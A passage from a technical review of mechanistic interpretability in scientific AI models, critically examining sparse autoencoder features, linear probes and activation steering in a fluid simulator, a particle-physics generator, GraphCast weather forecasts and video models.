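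Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found that even without steering, Walrus's one-step predictions of shear flow looked correct but systematically had too little energy in medium-sized structures and too much in small ones.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also trained an SAE on block 20 of Walrus, with 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at a time. They ranked the features by how well their total activity tracked enstrophy over one simulation. The best rank correlation was 0.85, and about 10% of the features exceeded the significance threshold of 0.30. They set that threshold by shuffling the enstrophy values, which made it too lenient for a quantity that changes smoothly over time.

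Early in two simulations with different parameters, the top features were active in very similar places, but this similarity did not last as the flows developed. A feature for vortices should stay active wherever there is a vortex, so this is some evidence against the features forming a simple dictionary of physical concepts. It doesn't contradict the steering results, because the SAE covers only one layer in the middle of the network and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald did not intervene on its features.

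*PhysSAE* (Nandita N., 2026) did include random controls in its study of physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a given equation. It removed SAE features from the last hidden layer by changing h to h − α·z_k·d_k, where z_k is the activity of feature k and d_k is its direction. Across six families of equations, removing the features that corresponded best to physical quantities affected smaller regions than removing matched random features. But if the output is a linear function w·h + b, as is usual in such networks, the change at each point is −α·z_k·(w·d_k). Only z_k varies from point to point, so the affected region is the region where the feature was active. A small region therefore shows that the feature is sparse, whether or not it has a physical meaning.

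### Moving the mass of the Z boson

In particle physics, steering can have an effect that is easy to measure. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, tried to change the mass of a particle in simulated collisions. The Z boson can decay into two muons, whose energies E and momenta p give the mass of the particle that produced them:

m² ≈ 2(E₊E₋ − p₊·p₋)

Muon pairs from Z bosons form a mass peak near 91.2 GeV, where GeV is the usual unit of mass in particle physics. Pairs from two lighter particles, the J/ψ and the Υ, form peaks near 3.1 and 9.5 GeV.

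ShellFlow is a transformer with about 3 million parameters. It generates the energies and directions of the particles in a collision by refining random noise in 200 steps. It learned from about 800 million real collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, without labels for which muons came from which particle, but one of its training losses rewarded accurate masses.

Urquía-Calderón and colleagues first tried steering with vectors from a difference of means and from a linear probe on the activations. This changed the range of masses, but not in a way that made physical sense. Their result is a reason for caution about Walrus, where the same method gave plausible pictures that nobody has checked against a measured quantity.

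They then built the vectors from gradients. For each muon pair and each generation step k, they calculated G_k, the gradient of log m with respect to the activations of the two muons. This is a vector of 256 numbers. Adding α·ξ_k to the activations at every step changes the logarithm of the mass by approximately

α·(sum of G_k·ξ_k over all 200 steps)

To affect only the Z, they scaled each gradient to length 1 and chose the ξ_k that maximised the ratio

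(mean squared G_k·ξ_k for Z pairs) / (sum of the same mean for Z, J/ψ, Υ and all other pairs)

Based on the gradients, the mass should follow M(α) = M(0)·e^(0.122α). In a separate set of a million muon pairs, increasing α from −3 to 3 raised the fitted mass from 62 to 131 GeV, compared with 90.6 GeV without steering. The best-fitting coefficient of α was 0.1255, with an R² of 0.9998. The muons' sideways momentum also shifted to about half the new mass, as the decay requires. For α between −1 and 1, the number of pairs at each mass below 60 GeV changed by less than 4% on average. Steering with random vectors of the same length kept the fitted Z mass between 89 and 92 GeV and changed the counts at lower masses more.

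This prediction holds for a 45% increase in mass, and the other peaks stay in place. As with MOMENT, a linear response to a small push would be weak evidence. The effect is linear in the logarithm of the mass, not in the mass itself. The main defect is that the peak also broadens, because muon pairs respond by different amounts. The steering also becomes less selective at greater strengths, with an average change of 11% below 60 GeV at α = −2.

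An ablation tested whether ShellFlow itself uses these directions. Replacing the component along each direction with its average made the Z peak about 18% broader, compared with 1% to 4% for random directions, and left the lower masses unchanged. The peak remained, so ShellFlow doesn't depend on this component alone to produce a Z. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues also built vectors for a range of masses that contains no particle. These moved the masses about half as strongly, but removing them had no effect. Steering a quantity therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the network has a feature for it.

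The results only partly support the intervention form of the hypothesis, which requires one fixed vector, because the method needs a different vector at each of the 200 steps, and the early and late vectors for the Z are perpendicular. The choice of layer also matters, and the main results come from the second of six blocks. In the first block, even random vectors disturbed the whole output. In the last, the predicted change in mass was only about 0.003% per unit of α. Fear and colleagues steered Walrus only at its last block and left other layers to future work.

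## Weather features inside GraphCast

Researchers can check internal features better on weather than on the fluid simulations used with Walrus, because catalogues record where and when cyclones and other phenomena occurred. Several groups have used such catalogues to examine GraphCast, DeepMind's global weather model. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the change over the next six hours, and it can be run on its own predictions to produce a longer forecast. An encoder maps wind, temperature, humidity and other fields from a quarter-degree grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes around the globe, where each node holds an activation of 512 numbers. In each of 16 layers, the nodes exchange messages along the edges of the mesh and add the results to their activations. A decoder turns the final activations back into weather fields. The model has 36.7 million parameters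 and was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

### Detectors for cyclones, rivers and blocking

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly ERA5 state between 1979 and 2019. They saved 2.39 billion activations from layer 8 and trained TopK SAEs on them. Their main SAE has 4,096 features, and at most 32 can be active at a node.

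To link features to weather, they used hand-labelled maps of tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) and atmospheric blocking for 2019 to 2021. For each feature, they fitted a separate logistic probe,

p = σ(a·z + b)

where z is the feature's activity at a node, σ is the logistic function and p is the estimated probability that the node lies inside, say, a cyclone. Only about one node in 10,000 does, so they weighted the training loss to make the two classes count equally. They scored the probes with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged nodes that are correct) and recall (the share of cyclone nodes that the probe flags).

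The best cyclone feature, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48. It is active in all the major ocean basins and tracks individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021. The best single neuron (one of the 512 numbers in the activation) scored 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette regard as essentially random.

The neuron may be more informative than its F1 score suggests, because F1 depends on how rare cyclones are. If 100 of a million nodes lie in a cyclone, a probe that flags all 100 and 2% of the rest raises about 20,000 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.01, even though it classifies 98% of the nodes correctly. If 10,000 of the nodes lay in a cyclone, the same probe would score 0.50. A loss that weights the classes equally does little to discourage those false alarms, whereas an SAE feature avoids most of them because it is exactly zero at most nodes. The comparison therefore partly measures sparsity.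 A linear probe on all 512 numbers at once would test more directly whether GraphCast represents cyclones linearly, but MacMillan and Ouellette report only probes on single features and single neurons.

The best features scored lower for atmospheric rivers than for cyclones, while the best neuron scored 0.30, better than one of the SAEs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that neurons do well because rivers correlate strongly with water vapour. Rivers also cover more nodes than cyclones, which raises F1 for the reason just given. In maps of a storm that hit the western United States in February 2019, one river feature followed vapour transport, not just the amount of moisture. *GraphCast* (2022) notes that vapour transport is a non-linear combination of wind and humidity, so the network would have had to compute a feature that tracked it, but one storm is weak evidence for such a feature.

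No SAE feature reliably detected blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place for days and diverts the usual westerly winds. The best F1 across all the SAEs was 0.1, about the same as flagging every node would score if blocking covered 5% of the globe. One possible reason is that a blocking high is defined partly by its persistence, and GraphCast's two input states are only six hours apart. Its activations may therefore not distinguish a high that will stay from one that is passing through. Blocking could also be represented by several features together, none of which detects it well alone.

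*Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) offers another explanation, that standard SAEs miss phenomena with a threshold. Cheon trained two SAEs on SONNY, a 20.5-million-parameter weather transformer. One was standard, and the other learned a separate response curve for each feature. Only the second had a feature centred on western Europe during the June 2019 heatwave, which accompanied a blocking high. The closest match in the standard SAE was 51° away. Both SAEs located a typhoon to within 3°.

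This is weak evidence against linear representation. The learned curves affect only how the SAE calculates each feature's activity, and its decoder still adds up fixed directions. The standard SAE explained slightly more of the variance, 86.6% against 84.2%. It can also represent a threshold, since it keeps a feature at zero until a weighted sum of the activation is large enough. Nearly half of its features were dead, so it may have missed the heatwave because it trained badly. When Cheon added the heatwave direction to SONNY's activations, forecast temperatures over Europe rose almost exactly in proportion to how much of it was added, although, as with MOMENT, proportionality alone is weak evidence.

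### Daily cycles, sea ice and an untrained network

Many of GraphCast's features vary with the time of day or year. MacMillan and Ouellette averaged each feature's activity over the globe and found peaks at periods of a day, half a day, a year and half a year. The half-periods arise because a feature active by day on one side of the planet is active again when day reaches the other side. Some daily features respond to deserts or oceans in the early morning, and one responds to rainforests in daylight. If GraphCast stores the time of day on a circle, an SAE would probably split it into features for different hours, as in the phase example. One could test this by measuring whether the directions of these features lie close to a plane.

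Two seasonal features track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's variables. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers sea ice, but they acknowledge showing only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, and GraphCast receives temperatures and information about time and location, so a feature for cold polar surfaces would show much the same pattern. A stricter test would subtract the average seasonal cycle from both the feature activations and the ice extent before comparing them.

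MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the SAE training on a randomly initialised GraphCast, and its features had daily and seasonal peaks too. The peaks are therefore not evidence of learning, since the data themselves contain strong cycles. But the 20 most active features in the trained network appeared to follow atmospheric phenomena, while those in the random network mainly responded to particular regions.

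But that comparison was made by eye, and the paper gives no cyclone F1 for the random network. A deep low surrounded by strong winds is one of the most distinctive patterns in GraphCast's input, so a random network may preserve enough of it to allow fairly good cyclone detection. The labels and the random network's SAE already exist, so computing this F1 would take little extra work.

Other features reflect the mesh rather than the weather, and some are always active at the same nodes. The mesh comes from repeatedly subdividing an icosahedron, and nodes from the early stages have extra long-range connections. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) removed one of the features that are always active at the same nodes, and the global error in the two-day forecast of 500 hPa height rose by 19%. Removing a land-related feature with similar coverage had almost no effect.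 Many of the other mesh features mattered less. As with Chronos-T5, replacing the feature with its average value would show whether it acts as more than a constant. Either way, an SAE direction can strongly affect the forecast without representing anything in the atmosphere.

### Strengthening and weakening storms

MacMillan and Ouellette also tested whether feature 3243 affects the forecast. They multiplied its activity by 1 + γ and then added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The edit to an activation v therefore reduces to

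v′ = v + γ·z·w

where w is the feature's direction. With γ = 0, nothing changes, so reconstruction error can't distort the result as it probably did in Mishra's ablations of Chronos-T5.

The experiment started from Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly, and applied the edit at each of 40 forecast steps, which covered ten days. Positive values of γ strengthened the winds and lowered the central pressure, and negative values did the reverse. The effect grew steadily with γ between −0.5 and 0.1, and the storm kept roughly its original path and weakened over land. At γ = 0.5, the storm became unphysical. Other cyclones responded similarly.

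They then made the kind of physical check that is missing for Walrus. In a cyclone, the pressure gradient roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

g·∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f·v

Here v is the wind speed around the eye, r is the distance from the eye, Z is the height of a pressure surface, g is gravity and f is the Coriolis parameter, which depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. For moderate values of γ, the forecast winds matched the winds calculated from the pressure field. Mass conservation and vertical force balance also held about as well as in the unedited forecast.

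These checks show that the edited forecasts contain plausible storms, but not that the direction encodes the balance. Eight more layers follow the edit at each step and could repair an inconsistent state, a possibility that MacMillan and Ouellette raise. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, give some reason to expect such repairs. They fitted one linear transformation and offset per layer, then used GraphCast's decoder to turn intermediate activations into weather maps. Large-scale winds were in balance with the pressure field at every layer, while smaller-scale winds came into balance in the later layers.

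The edit also can't create a cyclone, because it does nothing where z is zero. A stronger storm presumably makes the feature more active, so each edit makes the next one larger, which may be why the run with γ = 0.5 became unstable. Adding a fixed amount of w over calm tropical ocean would be a more direct test of the intervention form of the hypothesis.

MacMillan and Ouellette didn't compare feature 3243 with other directions, but Gu and Last used such controls on the same SAE. They chose one feature associated with convection and one with low-level vorticity. They stress that these labels are statistical associations and don't establish what the features represent. In seven rapidly intensifying storms, they changed each feature's activity z to

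z′ = z + (α − 1)·max(z − z_normal, 0)

where z_normal is its usual activity at that place and time of year without a storm. Setting α = 0 removes the excess that the storm causes, and α above 1 amplifies it. The errors in the table are for the storm's minimum pressure, compared with ERA5.

| Measure (median of seven storms) | Convection feature | Vorticity feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deepening lost when α = 0 | 2.5 hPa | 3.0 hPa |
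| Reduction in error, best α for each storm | 51% | 42% |
| Error, α chosen from the other six storms | 7.4 hPa | 2.5 hPa |

Removing the excess from features that are active about as often but aren't associated with the storm reduced the deepening by less than 0.1 hPa. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the two directions when it forecasts intensification. The gains from amplifying them are less impressive, because Gu and Last picked the best α with hindsight. When α was chosen from the other storms, amplifying the convection feature made the forecasts worse than the unmodified ones, which had a median error of 6.4 hPa. Amplifying the vorticity feature still helped, but adding the other storms' average error to the forecast did slightly better, at 2.3 hPa.

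In a forecast of Ida, doubling three vorticity features together at every step raised the activity of the cyclone feature by about 65% after two days. Storm strength in this model therefore responds to several dictionary features, so it is hard to treat the cyclone feature as an elementary signal that can be controlled separately. The feature directions may also overlap, and the cosines between them would measure how much.

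### Presence, intensity and structure

Scaling a feature may strengthen a hurricane even if the feature is normally little more than an on–off detector. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) examines whether features track a storm's position, intensity and pressure structure. Liu, Li and colleagues trained five SAEs with different random seeds at each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared the SAEs' features with 205 cyclones at 2,115 points in time in 2018 and 2019.

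The table gives results for one SAE at layer 8. The third column describes feature 613, whose active nodes best matched the cyclones' positions. The last column estimates how many features share the match to each attribute. Liu and colleagues calculate this by converting the features' scores into fractions p that add up to 1, then taking 1/(sum of p²). The result is 10 if ten features split the total score equally, and 1 if a single feature has all of it.

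| Attribute | Comparison | Feature 613, median | Effective number of features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | F1 between active nodes and the area with winds above 34 knots | 0.512 | 18.5 |
| Intensity | Peak activity minus the storm's pressure deficit, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.180 | 703.1 |
| Structure | Rank correlation between activity and low pressure around the storm | 0.644 | 59.5 |

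Position is fairly concentrated in one feature, since the next-best has an F1 of only 0.203. Intensity seems to be spread over hundreds of features, but the measure may be too easy to satisfy. If three storms have rescaled intensities of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.6, a feature that responds to each with 0.25 has a median error of 0.15. A feature that is never active has a median error of 0.25, so the constant response counts as a 40% improvement even though it contains no information about intensity. Many of the 703 features could be like this. Requiring each feature's activity to correlate with intensity across storms would have excluded them.

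The structure measure has a similar weakness. A feature that is on in the lowest-pressure half of the region and off elsewhere has a rank correlation of 0.87 with low pressure, well above feature 613's 0.644. Feature 613 could therefore get its score by marking the storm's core without representing how deep the storm is.

The features varied with the seed. At layer 8, the best position F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one SAE, even among the top four features, the one that best matched position was not the one that best matched structure. Liu and colleagues emphasise that, across seeds, several features relate to each attribute and some of the features that match position also match structure. They conclude that no single SAE feature should be identified with the information about a cyclone. This seems right, and it counts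 against treating any one SAE's features as the model's basic components.

Their clearest result is that the features shift across layers from matching a cyclone's current position to matching its later one. In each SAE, they chose the feature that best matched the current position and compared the same activity with the storm six hours later. Up to layer 7, the features matched the current position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 on, they matched the later position better, and the same was true of pressure structure from layer 9 on. Choosing features this way favoured the current position, so it is unlikely to have caused the shift. The result also agrees with Beylich and colleagues, whose decoded forecasts improved with each layer.

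Liu and colleagues say their results show that the features correspond to weather phenomena, but not that GraphCast uses them. They tested only one dictionary size and one sparsity level, on two years of weather and single-step forecasts. GraphCast may represent atmospheric rivers in a similar way. According to Liu and colleagues, Mathai and colleagues found in *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (2026) that features for these rivers track their intensity and persist across layers.

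### What a detector leaves open

Feature 613 behaved much like a detector during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. It was weak and patchy while the storm developed, matched the mature storm closely (F1 of 0.846 at one point), and faded near the end while the cyclone was still present. But the SAE could produce this pattern even if GraphCast represents intensity smoothly, because TopK sets a weak cyclone signal to zero whenever 32 other features are stronger.

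A good detector therefore supports the measurement form of the hypothesis for the presence of a mature cyclone, because a weighted sum of the activation and a cutoff are enough to find one. It doesn't show whether that sum grows in proportion to intensity. One could test this by comparing the feature's value before TopK with central pressure, then fitting a linear probe for pressure to all 512 numbers in the activation and testing it on storms left out of the fitting. If the full probe did much better than the single feature, intensity would be linearly readable but spread over several dictionary entries.

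The number of features that represent cyclones may also depend on dictionary size. MacMillan and Ouellette found that dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 features gave better cyclone detectors than larger ones, but they found no clear trend for rivers. They suggest that larger dictionaries may split cyclones by region, with separate features for Atlantic hurricanes and Pacific typhoons. This would lower each feature's score even if no information were lost. For example, if a perfect detector split into four features, each detecting a different quarter of the cyclone nodes with no false positives, each would have an F1 of only 0.4. Fitting a probe to several features together would distinguish splitting from a real loss of accuracy.

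## Motion in video models

Unlike GraphCast, which receives wind speeds as numbers, a video model receives only pixels and has to compare frames to work out an object's speed and direction. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues probed two families of video encoder for this information: V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting its own internal representations of masked or future parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. They found that a linear probe can read the direction of motion very accurately, but concluded that the encoders represent it in dozens of dimensions and that no single vector can steer it.

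### Rolling balls and impossible events

Joseph and colleagues generated 392 videos of a ball moving across a frictionless floor, seen from above. The videos combine eight directions, 45° apart, with seven speeds and seven starting positions. Each lasts two-thirds of a second. In another 280 videos, the ball starts at rest and accelerates at one of five constant rates.

The smallest V-JEPA 2 model that Joseph and colleagues tested has 24 layers. It divides a 16-frame video into 1,568 tokens, each covering a small square of the image over two frames, and each token's activation at a given layer is a vector of 1,024 numbers. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens and fitted a linear probe to the result. The direction probe has two outputs, sin θ and cos θ, which avoids the problem of fitting a straight line to an angle, as in the phase example.

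They also used IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated scenes in matched pairs. In one video of each pair, an object impossibly vanishes, changes shape or breaks off its path. The probe has to distinguish the possible videos from the impossible ones.

In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy on IntPhys jumped from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle third and then declined. Joseph and colleagues call this transition the physics emergence zone. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably. The ball's direction became reliably readable at the same depth, with an R² of 0.97. Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the earliest layers.

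Speed can, unsurprisingly, be decoded in earlier layers than direction. Each token covers two frames, and the image changes more between them when the ball moves faster, whichever way it is going. The early layers also contained some information about direction, since probes decoded it moderately well from an average over tokens. Between layers 7 and 8, probes abruptly became better at decoding direction from a single token. After this transition, a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half. This is good evidence for a linear representation, since the same weights decode direction wherever the ball is.

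The result for acceleration is less clear. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need to represent velocity first, because probes can read acceleration as early as velocity. But every ball in the acceleration videos starts at rest and moves with constant acceleration a for the same time T, so its average speed is aT/2. A probe could therefore predict a ball's acceleration perfectly from its average speed. If the starting speed varied, average speed would no longer determine acceleration.

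Some of their controls suggest that the transition is specific to tasks that depend on event order. Probes for detecting shuffled frames improved at the same depth, while probes for counting objects and classifying still images didn't. They don't report a baseline from an untrained network, which would matter most for speed, since a random network might preserve the amount of change between frames.

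The IntPhys result may not extend to harder scenes. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that linear probes stayed near chance at every layer on IntPhys 2, which has more varied settings and more complex violations. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports more positive results on the same benchmark. Physical information was weakest in the early layers and easiest to read in the intermediate to late layers, though the results depended heavily on the type of probe.

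### Do direction and plausibility share a representation?

Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't reuse its representation of direction when it judges plausibility. They tested this because a network might judge plausibility by tracking each object's direction and detecting impossible changes. The average angles between the subspaces used by the direction probes and the plausibility probes were about 70°, and the subspaces overlapped no more than expected for random subspaces of the same size.

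That conclusion is too strong. A sudden reversal is a change in direction, and detecting one requires a nonlinear computation, such as taking the size of the difference between the directions at two times. A network could read the directions from one subspace and write the result to another. The two subspaces could be perpendicular even though the network computed one quantity from the other.

They also intervened on the attention heads in the emergence zone by blocking attention between nearby tokens.

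| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | IntPhys accuracy | Image classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 steps in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Both abilities depend on local attention much more than image classification does, but in different ways. Blocking attention to nearby times reduces IntPhys accuracy almost to chance, while direction remains fairly easy to decode. This difference is better evidence for separate computations than the angles are.

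### A ring of direction-tuned units

Joseph and colleagues then examined individual units in the MLP layers of V-JEPA 2. For each unit, they fitted the response

y = β₀ + β₁·cos θ + β₂·sin θ

and calculated the direction that produces the largest response. At layer 8, most units fitted this curve well and their preferred directions covered the full circle. At layer 0, the tuning was disorganised. They found no such ring for speed. They compare the ring to the population codes that neuroscientists have found for motion in the brain, in which many neurons with different preferred directions jointly represent one angle.

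A ring of this kind needs only two dimensions. If the layer's activation contains cos(θ)·u + sin(θ)·v, the two-dimensional code from the phase example, then unit i responds with u_i·cos(θ) + v_i·sin(θ), a smooth wave that peaks at the unit's preferred direction. If the entries of u and v vary from unit to unit, the preferred directions spread around the circle. A layer can therefore have thousands of direction-tuned units even if it encodes direction in a single plane.

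### Counting dimensions by projection

The claim of high dimensionality comes from a different procedure. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the component of every activation along the probe's weights, and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until performance was close to chance. They used the number of probes to estimate how many independent features carry the information. The estimate was about 20 for distinguishing possible from impossible events and 40 to 50 for direction in the emergence zone, rising to as many as 80 near the output.

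The estimate depends a good deal on the details of the analysis. The table compares three of their analyses of direction. The last two use layer 8 of the same model.

| Analysis | Stops when | Number of probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main count | R² falls below 0.3 | 40–50 |
| Comparison with plausibility | R² falls below 0.1, or the error exceeds 80° | 68 |
| Steering, with 240 training videos | R² falls below 0.1 | 25 |

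A more basic problem is that this procedure can count one feature many times. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂, where the feature s has a variance of 1 and the noise terms n₁ and n₂ have variances of 0.01 and 1. Changing s moves the activation along the single direction (1, 1), so the feature is encoded linearly in one dimension. The best probe relies almost entirely on x₁, which is much less noisy. Its weights are proportional to (100, 1), and its R² is 0.99. Removing the component along those weights leaves x₂ almost unchanged, so a second probe still gets an R² of about 0.5. The procedure therefore counts two dimensions for a one-dimensional feature. With more coordinates and more levels of noise, the count can be much higher.

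Removing the component along (1, 1) instead would leave only the difference between the two noise terms, and no probe could recover s. More generally, a linear regression can use only the covariance between the activations and its target. For direction, the targets are sin θ and cos θ, which give two covariance vectors. Removing the two dimensions they span makes the angle linearly unreadable in any network, in the sense that the best linear regression on the remaining activations just predicts the average.

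The count of 40 to 50 therefore seems to measure redundancy, meaning the number of partly independent ways to read the direction from the activations. The results for speed also suggest this, since speed is a single number with no ring, yet its count was between 16 and 31 across the layers.

Joseph and colleagues also noticed that the probes' scores for direction followed a sawtooth pattern as the procedure went on. They attribute this to pairs of sine and cosine features, but the cause remains unclear, because each probe has outputs for both the sine and the cosine, so each step should remove both members of a pair.

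### Steering the decoded direction

To test whether these dimensions control the direction, Joseph and colleagues edited the activations at layer 8. They replaced the part of each activation that lies in the probes' subspace with values that made the probes output a target angle. Editing along one probe left an average error of more than 80°, hardly better than no edit, while editing along all of them brought the error below 0.5°.

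Both results follow largely from how the probes were built. Each new probe is trained on activations with the earlier probes' directions removed, so its weights are perpendicular to theirs. Editing the activations along one probe's weights therefore can't change the other probes' outputs. If an edit is chosen to make every probe output 90°, the error measured with those same probes will be close to zero.

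The held-out test is more informative. Joseph and colleagues built the steering subspace from 240 videos, trained a separate evaluation probe on the other 103, and steered this second group towards 90°. Without steering, the evaluation probe's estimates were on average 82.9° from the target. The error was still above 50° with one to five steering probes, but fell to 11.9° with 20. The estimates also moved away from the true directions, as they should if steering works. So the edits change the direction estimated by an independently trained probe.

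Even this test doesn't show that steering requires 20 probes. Joseph and colleagues steered along the weights of their probes, which, as Yao and colleagues argued, differ in kind from steering vectors. In the two-coordinate example, adding a vector along the first probe's weights changes x₁ and barely changes x₂, but adding a multiple of (1, 1) changes both by the right amount.

The equivalent edit for the rolling ball would be to add the mean activation for balls moving at 90° minus the mean for balls moving in the current direction, a difference of means like those used with MOMENT and Walrus. On average, this shifts the direction read by any accurate linear probe by the correct amount. The error should therefore be close to the evaluation probe's 4.9° error on unsteered videos, as long as the means come from enough data. With eight directions, all the differences lie in a space of at most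 seven dimensions, and in a plane if the means form a perfect ring. However, Joseph and colleagues report that editing only the ring in the MLP layers failed to steer direction effectively, though they give no figures. Those layers also add to activations that already contain some information about direction, which the edit would have left in place.

All of these measurements use probes, so none shows whether V-JEPA 2 relies on the direction. Its predictor, the part that forecasts the representations of missing patches, could test this. If the model does rely on the direction, then after the edit the predictor should forecast the ball further along the new path. Joseph and colleagues contrast their results with the steering of Walrus along single directions, but the Walrus experimenters looked at the simulated flow instead of using probes, so the results aren't directly comparable.

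The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is better than the emphasis on high dimensionality suggests. The measurement form of the hypothesis, as Park and colleagues define it, holds very well for sin θ and cos θ, though the intervention form remains untested. The results rule out a compact code that gives direction a single dimension, but no such code could represent a full circle of angles, as in the phase example.

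### Single concept vectors in VideoMAE

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports the opposite result for plausibility, where one vector is enough to steer the model's output. The model is VideoMAE-base, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. Alam trained probes on IntPhys and used the weights of the best one, at layer 5, as a steering vector. Adding five times this vector to every token raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.

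The probability comes from the same probe that supplied the vector. If the probe computes w·h + b, adding a positive multiple of w to h increases the output whatever w represents, so a probe trained on random labels would also pass this test. Steering V-JEPA 2 along the vector from a single direction probe would count as a complete success by the same standard.

Alam also added the vector at each layer in turn and found an effect at layers 0 to 5 but none at layers 6 to 11. Alam takes this to mean that the representation of physics is localised in the emergence zone and earlier layers. But Alam always measured the effect at layer 5, which changes at later layers can't affect. Showing that steering changes the network's behaviour would require measuring something later, such as the pixels that VideoMAE's decoder reconstructs. Alam also doesn't report steering with a random vector of the same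 length, which would be a useful control.

This model shows little sign of an emergence zone. Accuracy was 69.8% at layer 0 and 70.1% at layer 5, a difference well within the variation between folds. Alam defines the zone as the layers within five percentage points of the best, which would include even the final layer, at 66.0%.

Even the 70% figure may be too high. When a probe scored below 50% on the validation videos, Alam reversed its sign and reported the reversed probe's accuracy. Scores below chance can arise when one video of a matched pair is in the training set and the other is in the validation set. A probe that memorises the scene then gives the second video the wrong label, and reversing the probe makes this error count as a correct answer. Alam describes balancing the split but does not mention keeping pairs together. Joseph and colleagues used grouped folds, which can prevent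 this problem.

Alam's third claim is that different principles of physics have separate directions. The steering vectors for the three parts of IntPhys are at angles of 75.7°, 76.3° and 86.1° to one another. But two random vectors are typically within about 2° of perpendicular in 768 dimensions, and within about 7° in 64 dimensions, the number of principal components to which Alam restricted each probe. An angle of 86.1° is what one would expect if the vectors were unrelated or mostly noise, and the other two angles suggest a little overlap at most. Alam also interprets the 85.0° angle between a random vector and the plausibility vector as a sign of meaningful structure in the plausibility vector, but comparison with a random vector can't show that. A better comparison would be the angle between two vectors for the same principle, each trained on half of the videos. If that were also around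 80°, the angles between principles would not be evidence that the principles have separate directions.

Alam used the projection method and counted two or three dimensions for plausibility, compared with about 20 in V-JEPA 2. The models differ, and the probes also started at different accuracies. A probe that starts at 70% reaches chance after a much smaller drop than one that starts near 90%, so the lower count isn't good evidence of a more compact representation.

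### Physical quantities in video diffusion models

Video models allow a more direct test, because one can watch what the steered object does. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski et al., 2026) studies Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, three models with 5 to 14 billion parameters that turn a still image into a video. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. They work on a compressed version of the video, called a latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels.

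Kneifl and colleagues simulated 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a ball thrown through the air under varying gravity. They added noise to the latents, ran each model for one step and fitted ridge regressions to its activations. The main probes average only the tokens on and around the ball, about 1% to 2% of the total. The table gives R² when signal and noise are equally strong. The number in brackets is the margin over the same kind of probe fitted to the model's input.

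| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
| Rolling direction, x component | 0.99 (+0.07) | 0.99 (+0.25) | 0.87 (−0.01) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (+0.69) | 0.92 (+0.58) | 0.83 (+0.65) |
| Angle between colliding balls | 0.54 (+0.59) | 0.33 (+0.31) | 0.03 (−0.02) |

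When Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the labels between videos, R² fell slightly below zero, so overfitting doesn't explain the scores. Averaging over all tokens reduced R² for gravity to between 0.13 and 0.23, so someone who probed only this average might have concluded that the models hardly represent gravity.

However, choosing the tokens around the ball gives the probe some help, because the choice depends on where the ball is. In the rolling videos, the balls start near the centre and move away from it, so a ball's average position reveals a lot about its direction. Based on the published ranges of starting positions and speeds, the average position alone would predict each component of the direction with an R² of about 0.65. If the activations contain the positions of their tokens, the probe can use those positions even when the video is almost pure noise. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge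 that information may leak in this way. They found that tokens in a region mirroring the ball's path, far from the ball, still carried some information about direction, but much less than those on the ball. The global averages avoid this problem and still gave an R² of 0.80 or more for the x component of the direction in Wan and CogVideoX.

They also tested the probes on new scenes, such as a different floor, a rolling can or a different camera angle. Without any changes, 26 of 57 probes did worse than guessing the average. After they refitted only the scale and offset on ten videos from the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan, 0.91 for CogVideoX and 0.30 for Open-Sora. So in Wan and CogVideoX, the same direction in activation space mostly still works in a new scene, but the conversion into physical units has to be refitted.

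### Information the input already contains

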